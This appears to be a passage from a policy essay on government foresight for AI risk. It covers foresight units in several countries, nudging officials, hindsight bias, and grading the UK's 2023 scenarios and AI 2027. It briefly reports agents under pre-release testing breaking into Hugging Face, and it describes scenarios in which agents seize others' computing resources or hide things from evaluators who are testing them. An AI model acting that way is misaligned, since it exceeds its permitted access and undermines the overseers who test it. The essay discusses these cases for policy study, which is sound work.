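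The experiments leave the more serious form of the objection unanswered. Participants could worry about everything at once, whereas a parliament has limited days and an inspectorate has limited staff. Matthew Sisco and colleagues (2023) found that during the COVID-19 pandemic, people who worried more about the virus didn't worry less about climate change, but public attention to climate change fell as attention to the virus rose, suggesting that worry and attention can behave differently. Participants in the headline experiments were also exposed only once, and briefly, while a minister may hear about AI catastrophe for years from lobbyists and scientists who want her to act.

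When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it also narrowed the institute's work, announcing that it would concentrate on the most serious risks and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This case alone can't show whether attention to distant risks distracts from present harms, though critics could cite it as evidence. The government was also moving towards national security and economic growth for other reasons, and the institute's new priorities included crime, which is a present harm.

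The official could test the stronger objection among her own colleagues by asking each of them to divide 100 days of inspectors' time between present harms, such as biased decisions about benefits, and long-range ones. Half of them, chosen at random, would first read the Take-Off scenario. If the readers gave present harms 40 days and the others gave them 55, the scenario would have moved 15 days from present harms to long-range ones, even if everyone said they were just as worried about bias as before.

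Some of her proposals avoid the trade-off. Hospitals that can work for a week without AI are safer both from an ordinary software failure next month and from a serious accident in 2036. But testing whether an unreleased model hides its goals does little for someone denied a loan by an algorithm. If the paper recommends both, it should show how much money and staff time each would take.

### Who owns foresight in three governments

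A minister can ignore even a well-written paper if nobody expects her to reply. Where a government puts its foresight team affects whether anyone expects a reply.

The UK spreads foresight work across government. The Government Office for Science runs a central programme under the chief scientific adviser, with guides, training and networks for other departments. Many departments also have their own foresight teams. Permanent secretaries, the departments' most senior officials, meet regularly to discuss long-term topics, but departments are free to ignore what they hear.

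Singapore puts its central team closer to political power. Its defence ministry set up a scenario unit in the 1980s, and in 2009 the government founded the Centre for Strategic Futures in the Prime Minister's Office. Heng (2023), in *Futures Ecosystems and Nudges for Futures Literacy*, describes how the centre borrowed from British practice and helped spread foresight units through the ministries. Deputy secretaries from across the government meet every quarter to discuss the future, and more junior staff meet every two months. By 2013, about 150 officers were doing foresight work.

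Finland also has a foresight unit in its prime minister's office and involves parliament more than the other two countries do. Every ministry writes a review of the future every four years. Once each parliamentary term, the government sends parliament a report on the future, and a permanent Committee for the Future replies.

| | United Kingdom | Singapore | Finland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the work | Government Office for Science, with teams in departments | Centre for Strategic Futures, with units in ministries | Foresight unit in the prime minister's office, with reviews by each ministry |
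| Whom it reaches | The chief scientific adviser and permanent secretaries | The Prime Minister's Office and deputy secretaries | The prime minister's office, ministries and parliament |
| What prompts a response | Mainly persuasion | Mainly the backing of senior officials | A government report that a parliamentary committee answers |

Finland has the strongest formal arrangement of the three, but its record is less impressive. The Sustainable Governance Indicators, in which country experts assess how well governments work, give Finland 9 out of 10 for its capacity for foresight and innovation, though the score seems to reflect what institutions exist more than what they achieve. According to the accompanying text, the unit's effect on the ministries is unclear and its meetings with them are sporadic. Finnish plans still tend to assume a single future, and the government has cut a research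 programme in the prime minister's office to save money.

Singapore's arrangement has a different weakness because it depends on particular people. Peter Ho, a former head of the civil service, was instrumental in founding the centre, and an official there told Heng that the work still needs patrons to survive. The same party has governed Singapore since 1959, so a minister there can be more confident than most that her colleagues will be in office when a long-term policy produces results. A government that copied the quarterly meetings would not gain this continuity.

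A legal duty can protect foresight work when its supporters leave. New Zealand's Public Service Act 2020 requires each government department to publish a long-term briefing at least every three years, independently of ministers, so a minister can't block a briefing because it is embarrassing. SGI also describes Estonia's Foresight Act, which gives a parliamentary think tank a legal basis. But the think tank has little direct connection to the executive, and successive governments have struggled to agree even on short-term goals.

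These duties apply to the people who write about the future, but Wales has also placed one on those who receive the advice. Under a 2015 law, a commissioner for future generations can make recommendations to public bodies, which must follow them or publish their reasons for doing something else. The official could adapt this for her law. The inspectorate would report on the signposts to a parliamentary committee every year. Within 60 days, the minister would have to name an action, a date and the person responsible, or explain why she will do nothing. She would have to sign the reply, although it could still lack substance.

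### What became of the UK scenarios

The British AI scenarios are a good test of whether foresight affects decisions without such a duty. The Government Office for Science says in its 2026 update that the original scenarios have been "used widely across government" to stress-test policies and are still in regular demand. The update's foreword and introduction name no department that used the scenarios and no policy that changed as a result.

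The scenarios had an early opportunity to influence policy, since the office wrote them for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The government launched the AI Safety Institute at that summit, but the institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers had announced in April 2023, before they announced the summit. Its launch is therefore weak evidence that the scenarios influenced policy. They may have shaped discussions at the summit, although no published record links them to a decision.

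The content of the scenarios makes their influence on policy harder to trace. The Government Office for Science drew three "low regret" priorities from the 2023 set: reducing bias, improving people's AI skills and working with other countries. Ministers who already supported all three would have pursued them anyway. The influence of a surprising recommendation, such as closing a popular programme, would have been easier to trace.

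Claims about other British foresight work have the same weakness. The defence ministry's foresight centre says that the national risk assessment used parts of its 2018 report on global trends. The centre's head of futures, quoted by Heng, says the same report triggered policy responses by informing the government's 2021 review of security and defence. He adds that the review brought the first rise in defence and security spending in a generation. He knows what his team sent to the review, but he is also describing his own unit's success, and defence budgets rise for many reasons.

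The American policy researcher Carol Weiss argued that research seldom settles a particular decision and more often changes, over years, how officials think about a problem. If she is right, the AI scenarios could matter even if no one could point to their effect. One of Heng's interviewees similarly hoped that foresight would lead to better questions. The scenarios may well have this kind of influence, but useless scenarios would also leave no evidence of an effect.

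The official can make her work easier to trace by adding a short form to each policy paper. Before reading the scenarios, the team writes down the option it prefers. Afterwards it records any change and the scenario that caused it. One entry might read: "We planned inspections only at laboratories. Open Frontier had too many to visit, so we added tests in hospitals." Someone could still invent a reason afterwards, so the team has to date the first entry before it opens the scenarios. If 30 papers contain no changes, she should ask whether the scenarios are worth the trouble.

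### Foresight training as a nudge

Heng, a political scientist at the University of Tokyo, asks whether foresight units can nudge officials to take extreme risks seriously. A nudge makes one choice more likely by changing how the choices are presented, such as by putting fruit beside the canteen till, without forbidding the others or greatly changing what they cost. Governments usually nudge citizens rather than their own officials.

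Heng notes that nudges are most useful when a choice is rare and difficult, and its results come late or are hard to read. All of this applies to a decision about an AI inspectorate. Foresight units could act as "choice architects", the behavioural scientists' term for people who arrange the options that others choose from. Heng draws on advice from David Halpern, who led the UK's Behavioural Insights Team, that a nudge should be easy, attractive, social and timely.

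His evidence comes from interviews with officials and consultants, mostly in the UK and Singapore, in 2022 and early 2023. One consultant said standard scenarios can be too complicated for their users and simpler tools may work better. British officials get exercises designed as treasure maps and horse races, and a pack of cards with 118 long-term trends. Singapore's centre sends out unfinished drafts so that busy colleagues feel less pressure when they comment. It began with what an official there called a "crazyesque roadshow", in which staff knocked on doors across the government to offer presentations and training.

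The social side of foresight work seems to matter most to the interviewees. One called the British network of foresight teams a "futures family", and another thought a few committed people were enough to start the work. It also matters who delivers a message. Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, took a personal interest in foresight, and officials paid attention because of who he was.

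Heng recalls that when he raised the existential risk from AI with some civil servants, one asked whether he meant "something like those Terminator movies". This is a single remark, and the speaker may have been joking or trying to understand, but it suggests that the words "existential risk" can make people think of a film before they have heard the argument. A consultant Heng interviewed spoke of policymakers' "allergic reaction" to the subject. For some readers, "What would our hospitals do for a week without AI?" may therefore be a better title than one that mentions existential risk. British officials similarly call a project strategic planning when a manager dislikes the word "futures".

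Few of the activities Heng describes are nudges in the strict sense. A training course teaches people a skill, which some psychologists call a boost rather than a nudge, and a network of colleagues is ordinary persuasion. British ministers take home papers in a red box every evening, and their private secretaries decide what goes into it. Heng's idea that a secretary with foresight training could include one or two papers about long-range risks does count as a nudge, because the minister could easily skip them.

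None of Heng's interviews shows that officials who received training or papers made different decisions. Most of the people he quotes produce, sell or promote foresight, and several have moved between government teams and consultancies, so they have reasons to think well of it. Heng treats the vocabulary that British and Singaporean officials now share as one sign of influence, but people can learn terms like "sense-making" without changing a policy. Even the enthusiasts admit some failures. A consultant told Heng that foresight specialists are not very good at connecting their work to outcomes. Interest in foresight has also repeatedly risen and fallen as chief advisers and governments changed.

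### How large are the effects of nudges?

If the official wants to rely on nudges, she needs to know how well they work in general, and researchers disagree. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 440 results from over 200 studies with about two million participants. They found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which means the average nudged person scored higher than about 67% of people who weren't nudged. Effects were largest for food choices.

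Later that year, [Maximilian] Maier and colleagues replied in the same journal with *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Journals are more likely to publish studies in which a nudge worked, so an average of published studies will be too high. Mertens and colleagues had found signs of this but thought it didn't undermine their main conclusion. Maier and colleagues used statistical models to estimate the average across all studies, including unpublished ones, and got 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14.

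If 20 in every 100 senior officials normally read a paper about long-range AI risk, a nudge with an effect of 0.43 would raise that to about 34, while one with an effect of 0.04 would raise it to about 21.

Other evidence suggests that nudges have a small positive effect. For *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos had access to every trial run by two American nudge units, so unpublished failures couldn't distort the average. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges raised the share who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points. In trials published in academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points. Part of that gap may be because academics often test stronger nudges in person, while government units mostly send letters and emails.

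Maier and colleagues found that effects varied widely, so some nudges may work well even if a typical one does almost nothing. Changing the default, such as enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out, tends to have a larger effect than giving people information, and most of the advice for foresight units is closer to giving information. The studies in this dispute also mainly concern citizens and customers, so even an agreed average wouldn't show how ministers respond to papers about AI.

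A ministry could run its own trial, but it may have too few officials to detect an effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 34%, it would need about 160 officials in each group. Detecting a rise from 20% to 21% would take more than 25,000 in each. The ministry would do better to test a change likely to have a large effect, such as putting a half-hour discussion of one scenario in every senior team's calendar unless the team cancels it. It should also measure whether the teams' plans changed, since people can sit through a meeting and forget it.

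A nudge with a small effect may still be worth using, because adding a paper to a box takes almost no effort. But it can't replace a duty to respond. Even if foresight training gets one more official in a hundred to read about a risk, the country still needs somebody whose job is to decide what to do about it.

### Is it manipulation?

Heng asks whether policymakers can be nudged to perceive extreme risks "in certain ways". This nudging goes further than teaching them to think about the future, because someone must first decide which perception is right. In the red-box example, an unelected private secretary would be steering the attention of an elected minister.

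People usually defend nudges by saying that some arrangement is unavoidable. Somebody has to choose the papers in the minister's box, and including only this week's problems also steers the minister towards the short term. That justifies making a selection, but not a slanted one. The transport workshops showed that a single scenario tends to pull readers towards policies that suit it. An official who favours an inspectorate and puts only Take-Off in the box is exploiting that effect, even if every sentence in the scenario is plausible.

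Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, accept that governments shouldn't use methods they would be unwilling to defend in public. The official can apply this standard by putting a note on the front of each paper explaining why it is in the box, who chose it and which scenario supports the opposite conclusion. The minister approves the list of topics once a year and can remove any of them. If the nudge stops working once she can see how it works, it depended on her not noticing, and the official should drop it.

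### Who chooses the futures

The choice of scenarios also influences ministers, and few people take part in making it. Experts helped choose the 2023 British scenarios, but members of the public were involved only after the scenarios had been written. For the 2026 update, the office describes a process of desk research, expert workshops and peer review.

In 2023, a research company called Thinks worked with the Government Office for Science and a government centre for data ethics to recruit 32 members of the public in three places, with varied backgrounds and opinions about AI. Each took part in two workshops, one in person and one online. They discussed the relative importance of safety, capability, use and constraints before and after seeing the scenarios, and considered how plausible each scenario was. In the second workshop, they checked the researchers' summary of their views and discussed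 who should do what.

Participants agreed that safety mattered most. They wanted AI to be capable enough to be useful, but were comfortable with less capable AI if it was safer, and saw laws and other constraints mainly as a way to achieve safety. They held the government and regulators responsible for making AI safe and protecting jobs. One participant said of developers' duties that "businesses wouldn't do it on their own". They found risks easier to imagine than benefits, and regarded large job losses as inevitable.

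Participants preferred the scenario AI Disappoints, in which progress is slow and investors lose interest. "The others were more gloomy," one participant explained. Some were content to waste money on disappointing technology if that avoided the dangers. A finance ministry might call the same scenario a failure, so choosing scenarios and labelling them good or bad is also a political judgement.

Participants may not want the future they preferred, since it was only the least frightening of five unpleasant ones. The office had deliberately left out any largely favourable future, and although the facilitators kept reminding participants of this, nobody could choose a world with capable, safe AI and secure jobs. But participants had expressed more concern than excitement before they saw any scenario, so the design doesn't explain all of their caution.

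The office acknowledges that the exercise was smaller and quicker than it should have been, and that participants were less well informed than they would have been in a full public dialogue. The experts it consulted thought larger deliberations were needed before the government designed rules for AI safety. Participants also ranked safety without having to weigh it against other public spending. They might have answered differently if asked whether to spend 100 million on inspectors or on nurses.

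Participants wanted the government to stop companies from making staff redundant because of AI, and to tax the gains to pay for retraining. These ideas were missing from the experts' list of priorities. Even if economists think the first idea unwise, ministers can't use a set of futures that omits it to see what would happen if voters demanded it.

For her own country, the official could involve the public before the scenarios are finished. She invites 40 residents, chosen by lot and paid for two weekends, and shows them the critical uncertainties without any scenario stories. They propose one future they would like and one they fear, and the experts may correct factual errors but not remove either future. Then she asks the residents to divide a fixed budget between inspectors, hospital backups and other public services. The minister sees the residents' answer next to the experts', with the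 disagreements left in.

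## Checking past foresight against events

Suppose Parliament passes the staged law in 2027. If nothing serious has happened by 2032, critics will tell the minister that anyone could have seen the danger was exaggerated. If an AI system fails badly in a hospital in 2031, critics will tell her that the failure was easy to predict. She can't answer either group unless she has kept a record of what people expected in 2026.

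### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff asked people to read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some readers got only the background, and on average gave a British victory a 34% chance. Others read the same text with an added sentence saying that the British had won, and on average estimated that this result had been 57% likely. Fischhoff told other groups that the war had ended differently, and each group rated the ending it was given as more likely than did readers who were given no ending. Readers were largely unaware that the added sentence had influenced them.

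Recalling one's own forecasts doesn't correct the error. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the probabilities of various events, and later asked them to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened.

The official therefore stores a dated file where nobody can edit it. It contains the experts' probabilities, the scenarios, the options the team rejected and why, and a list of what nobody knew at the time. In 2031, before she opens the file, her colleagues write down what they remember expecting.

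The file also helps people judge a decision by what its makers could have known. An adviser who gave an accident a 5% chance wasn't necessarily wrong if it happened, because events with a 5% chance happen about one time in twenty. But if the file shows that the adviser ignored the hospitals' warnings, ignoring them was a mistake whether or not an accident followed.

### Questions for a set of scenarios

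An official reviewing past foresight can give each forecast a Brier score, but she can't score a scenario that has no probability. For scenarios, she can instead check whether events fell outside every one in the set. Vague scenarios can pass this test, since "AI changes some jobs" fits almost any future, so she should also check what the set ruled out.

She can also check whether the scenarios included the uncertainties that mattered. To do this, she can ask five people who have never read the scenarios to list the ten developments since 2026 that mattered most for inspection, then count how many the scenarios covered. This is better than starting from the scenarios and looking for matching events, because she will find plenty of those even if the scenarios missed important developments. Finally, she can check whether the scenarios changed a decision by comparing the forms that teams filled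 in before and after reading them.

### The UK's 2023 papers, three years on

The British scenarios describe 2030, so it is too early to judge them fully. But two UK government papers from October 2023 contain claims that can already be checked: *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which includes short versions of the five scenarios, and *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. Both web pages are marked as updated in April 2025, so a careful reviewer would first compare them with copies saved in 2023.

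Most of the evidence about later events in this table comes from the 2026 edition of the scenarios by the Government Office for Science.

| Claim in 2023 | Events by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress is unlikely to slow by 2025 | The length of software task that AI completes half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026 | Right |
| Generative AI is unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025 | In 2025, Anthropic reported a spying campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work | Right on a strict reading |
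| Open-source models are highly unlikely to overtake the best commercial ones by 2025 | Closed models kept their lead, but open ones now match them after about three months | Right, though the lead is short |
| Demand for high-quality language data could exceed supply by 2026 | A newer estimate is that public human-written text may run out before 2030 | Probably too early |
| New companies are likely to join the frontier within 18 months, perhaps including Amazon and Apple | The leading developers now include xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, but not Amazon or Apple | Right about newcomers, wrong about the names |
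| In one scenario, open-source developers create highly autonomous agents in the late 2020s | In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face | Too late, and the wrong kind of developer |

Three of these claims have probabilities, because the security paper includes a yardstick in which "unlikely" means 25–35% and "highly unlikely" means 10–20%. At the midpoints of these ranges, the government gave a 30% chance to a slowdown, 30% to fully automated hacking and 15% to open-source models taking the lead. None of these happened, so the average Brier score is 0.07, which is good because lower scores are better. If a grader counts 90% automation as full automation, the average rises to 0.20. The dates are also unclear, since "by 2025" could mean the start or the end of the year, and the paper also uses the phrase "the next 18 months", a period that ended in April 2025.

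Even the better score is weak evidence of skill, because it rests on only three forecasts, all about things that didn't happen. Other claims can't be graded. The UK government wrote that synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content" by 2026, without defining a large proportion. It also thought unanticipated risks would almost certainly emerge, which nobody could prove wrong.

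The scenarios were better at describing kinds of failure than at predicting when they would happen. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, agents take over data and computing power belonging to others to complete their tasks, which resembles what happened at Hugging Face. In Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, evaluators can't tell whether a system is hiding something because it knows they are testing it. Developers were already facing a version of that problem by 2026. But in both scenarios the trouble begins with systems that people can already use, so neither prepared readers for serious damage during pre-release testing. That possibility matters most to the design of an inspectorate.

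Hindsight bias could make even this partial success look too impressive. The UK government listed eight broad categories of future risk and five capabilities that could make an existential threat more likely, and it described five future scenarios. With so many items, some were bound to resemble later events. A fair grader would also count the items that haven't appeared.

Events have contradicted AI Disappoints more than the other four scenarios. In it, AI in 2030 still struggles with multi-step tasks and usually needs close human supervision. According to the 2026 edition, AI systems already work with high autonomy and surpass experts in some fields. Progress could still disappoint investors, but the world would no longer match the scenario. The future that the members of the public had preferred therefore became obsolete about four years before its date.

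### What the 2026 edition changed

The Government Office for Science redid the scenarios because AI capabilities, investment and use had grown so much, and because relations between countries had changed. It highlights two political changes: the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that it had trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs, and American policy moved from safety towards growth.

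The team decided that the original critical uncertainties still covered the main unknowns, then rewrote all the evidence under them. The decision suggests that the original set included what mattered, although the office was judging its own earlier choice.

The largest change is to the bottom of the capability scale. In the Government Office for Science's 2023 set, the lowest outcome was a system limited to "call and response" with human oversight, which answers a request and then waits for the next one. In the 2026 set, the lowest outcome is a system that can automate many digital tasks but struggles with longer, open-ended ones. A capability score of 1 therefore describes a much stronger technology in the 2026 set than in the 2023 set, so the two sets can't be compared by their scores alone.

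Some changes correct the logic of the scenarios rather than updating the facts. The old scenario about job losses scored 3 out of 5 for the use of AI. The team raised this to 5 in its successor, Transformation Economy, because AI can't replace workers on a large scale unless many firms adopt it. Advanced AI on a Knife Edge scored 4 for safety, although its story was about a system that might escape control. Its successor, Take-Off, scores 1 and absorbs the main ideas of an overlapping scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI. A careful reader could have found these problems in 2023 without waiting for events.

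The office explains each change in a table but doesn't mark the old claims as right or wrong. Readers can see that a score moved from 3 to 5, but not whether the experts of 2023 tended to expect too much or too little. When the official publishes a new edition of her own set, she should also publish a list of which earlier claims were right, wrong or too vague to grade.

### Grading AI 2027

An American group wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) as a scenario that people could grade. It describes the arrival of superhuman AI through numbers and dated events, with one ending in which developers race and another in which they slow down. The group stated that their goal was predictive accuracy. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but that their median dates were somewhat later. The median can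 be later than the most likely year because artificial general intelligence could arrive much later than 2027 but not much earlier. Progress could therefore be slower than in the scenario and still match what the group expected.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published early that year by the AI Futures Project, compares the first year of the organisation's *AI 2027* scenario with what happened. For each measurable prediction, it calculates the pace of real progress relative to the scenario. If a test score takes six months to rise in the scenario, the pace is 75% if the same rise takes eight months in reality and 150% if it takes four.

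Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Several ways of combining the measures gave results between 58% and 66%, but treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In July 2026, the group revised its overall estimate to about 75%.

These differences matter for planning. The scenario runs for 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At 65% of the pace, the same events would take about 51 months and finish in the summer of 2029. At 75%, they would take 44 months and finish at the end of 2028. Both dates depend on a constant pace, which is doubtful because in the scenario AI speeds up its own development.

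The graders also had to choose what to measure and how to average it. One of their lowest scores was for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up programmers' work. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one grader explained that this score was low mostly because the group had revised its estimate of uplift at the start of the period. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its original estimate for early 2025 was too high because it didn't yet know of a METR study in which AI had slowed programmers down. Part of the apparent delay was therefore a correction to the starting point. Another score, 80%, was an average across two predictions about AI companies, whose revenue was ahead of the scenario while their market value was behind it.

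Publishing an unflattering 65% is a good sign, and the group explained its reasoning in enough detail for others to dispute it. But authors who grade their own predictions still decide which ones count and how to read the unclear ones. The official should give the grading to someone who didn't write the scenarios and, if possible, also to a second person working independently. Where the two disagree, the prediction was probably too vague.

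Outside graders also disagree. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He counts his own forecasts among those that were too slow. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Using figures from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real research there than *AI 2027* or the trend in METR's tests would suggest, and that the gap widened between June and October 2026.

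Both could be right, because AI may have improved faster on tests than most people expected and more slowly in daily work than the boldest forecasters expected. Naam's figures cover only a few months at two companies, which chose what to publish. An inspectorate needs to measure performance both on tests and in daily work. A model that does well only on tidy tests may still be dangerous if hacking resembles a tidy test.

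Forecasters keep revising their forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi reports that the AI Futures Project updated its forecasts again in November 2026, after a new METR report, generally towards earlier dates. He complains that people should have changed their minds months before. Frequent revisions are reasonable when evidence arrives quickly, but they make it easy to forget the original forecast, so a grader should score every dated version.

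Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote an earlier scenario in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) checks its claims and finds that the technical ones mostly held up. Kokotajlo expected chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and then agents. His political, geopolitical and cultural claims mostly failed. Nardo belongs to the same community of forecasters, but this verdict doesn't flatter it. Whether developers admit foreign inspectors is a political question, so the official shouldn't assume that people who predicted the technology well can answer it.

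### Longer records from Japan and conservation

AI scenarios have existed for only a few years, but other foresight work is old enough to check against decades of events. Japan's government has run a national Delphi survey of science and technology roughly every five years since 1971. Experts estimate when hundreds of possible developments will happen, usually within the next 30 years. Reviews of the first survey found that roughly two-thirds of the developments had happened at least in part, but fewer than a third in full.

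The success rate therefore depends on whether "partly realised" counts as success. Suppose a topic reads "A machine interprets conversations as well as a professional". If a machine does this for ten languages in a quiet room but fails in a noisy hospital, one reviewer could call the topic partly realised and another unrealised. Neither figure shows whether the developments arrived on time, because a development that experts expected in 1985 still counts as realised if it arrived in 1995.

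Some of the forecasts may have helped bring about what they predicted. Japanese ministries and companies used the surveys to plan research, and a topic that attracts money is more likely to succeed. A forecast of a danger can instead help prevent it. If experts warn that models will escape from tests, and the warning leads developers to prevent this by improving their controls, the forecast will look mistaken.

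Horizon scans have a shorter record. In 2009, the British ecologist William Sutherland and his colleagues listed 15 emerging issues that could affect nature conservation. Ten years later, they reviewed the list. Five issues, including microplastic pollution and lab-grown meat, had gained wide attention and had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had a small effect, and three had not emerged.

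Eleven useful warnings out of 15 is encouraging, but several of the reviewers had taken part in the original scan, so this was another case of people grading their own work. The review also covered only the 15 issues on the scan's list, so it can't establish how many important issues the scan missed. Nobody knows how well a simple rule would have done, such as picking 15 topics that scientists were writing about more each year.

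Both records suggest that experts can identify many developments that will matter, but are less reliable at predicting when and how fully these will arrive. That matches the British papers of 2023. So the official has some reason to trust a panel's list of AI dangers more than its dates. She can't apply the percentages to AI, because most of the Japanese topics were things people were trying to build, while a permanent loss of control is something nobody wants. It would also be a single event, and a success rate of two-thirds over hundreds of topics is little help in predicting one event.

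### Why influence is hard to measure

A scenario can be inaccurate and still useful if it leads a government to fix a weakness. This benefit is hard to measure because prevented harms can't be observed.

Before the year 2000, programmers around the world repaired computers because many older systems would have misread the date. Few serious failures followed. Some people took that as proof that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had been exaggerated. Neither view could be tested directly, because nobody could see what would have happened without the repairs. Countries that had done much less also had few failures, which supports the second view, but they may have benefited from repairs that foreign suppliers made for everyone.

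The official can't rerun the 2030s either, but she can run a method on some teams and not on others. Governments tend to use foresight once, early in making a policy, and seldom return to it when they evaluate the result. She would therefore have to plan the comparison before the work starts:

1. She recruits 40 policy teams from several ministries, each with a real plan to write in the next six months.
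2. She assigns 20 at random to stress-test their plans against a set of scenarios. The other 20 spend the same number of hours discussing theirs in the usual way, so that extra time can't explain a difference.
3. Every team submits its plan, with a list of what could go wrong and what it would do in each case.
4. Outside judges score the plans without knowing which teams used scenarios. An editor first removes phrases such as "Take-Off" that would give it away.
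5. Two years later, other judges list the events that disrupted each policy and check whether the plan had prepared for them.
6. The teams that went without scenarios can then use them for their next plan.

The two-year check is the most valuable step because it compares the plans with events. It also guards against a method that only makes plans longer, since a team that lists 50 dangers will look thorough to the judges but may have prepared for none of them. The evaluation should therefore record how much each team's precautions cost.

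Forty teams may be too few. With 20 in each group, the evaluation would have a good chance of detecting a benefit only if it were so large that the average team with scenarios outscored about 80% of the teams without them. Detecting a benefit half that size would take about 80 teams in each group, so several governments would have to run the same trial and combine their results. Scenarios could still work even if a small trial found no difference.

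A quicker version uses old decisions and gives results in a week instead of two years. The official gives teams the papers from a real policy choice made 15 years ago, with names and places disguised and anything dated after the decision removed. Half of the teams use scenarios. She then compares the teams' plans with what really happened, as in the torpedo fuse experiment on premortems. But there are few old cases involving AI, so she would have to use cases from other technologies, and any participant who recognises the case has to drop out because of hindsight bias.

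### How often to review AI work

The 2023 British scenarios give a rough idea of how long AI scenarios last. The government gathered its evidence between April and September 2023 and published short versions that October. The full report was dated January 2024 and included a warning that parts of it might soon be out of date, but it came out only in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's model had changed expectations about who could compete. By early 2026, the slowest scenario no longer described a possible 2030. A replacement set followed that June, 32 months after the short versions.

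A set of AI scenarios therefore needs replacing after about two years, even if it covers a much longer period. The inspectorate's official could check the dated claims and signposts every six months, which takes a day or two if the file is in order. Once a year, somebody outside the team could ask whether any scenario has become impossible and whether they all missed anything important that has happened. Every two years, the team would rebuild the set, starting from the critical uncertainties. It shouldn't wait for the next scheduled date if an event like the Hugging Face break-in overturns an assumption the law depends on.

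A team that reviews its scenarios more often may start rewriting them after every dramatic headline and end up following the news, so at each six-monthly check the official should add a dated note to the file and leave the scenarios unchanged. The two-year interval is based on a single set of scenarios from a period of very fast progress. If she finds nothing to change in two annual reviews in a row, she can keep the next set for three or four years.
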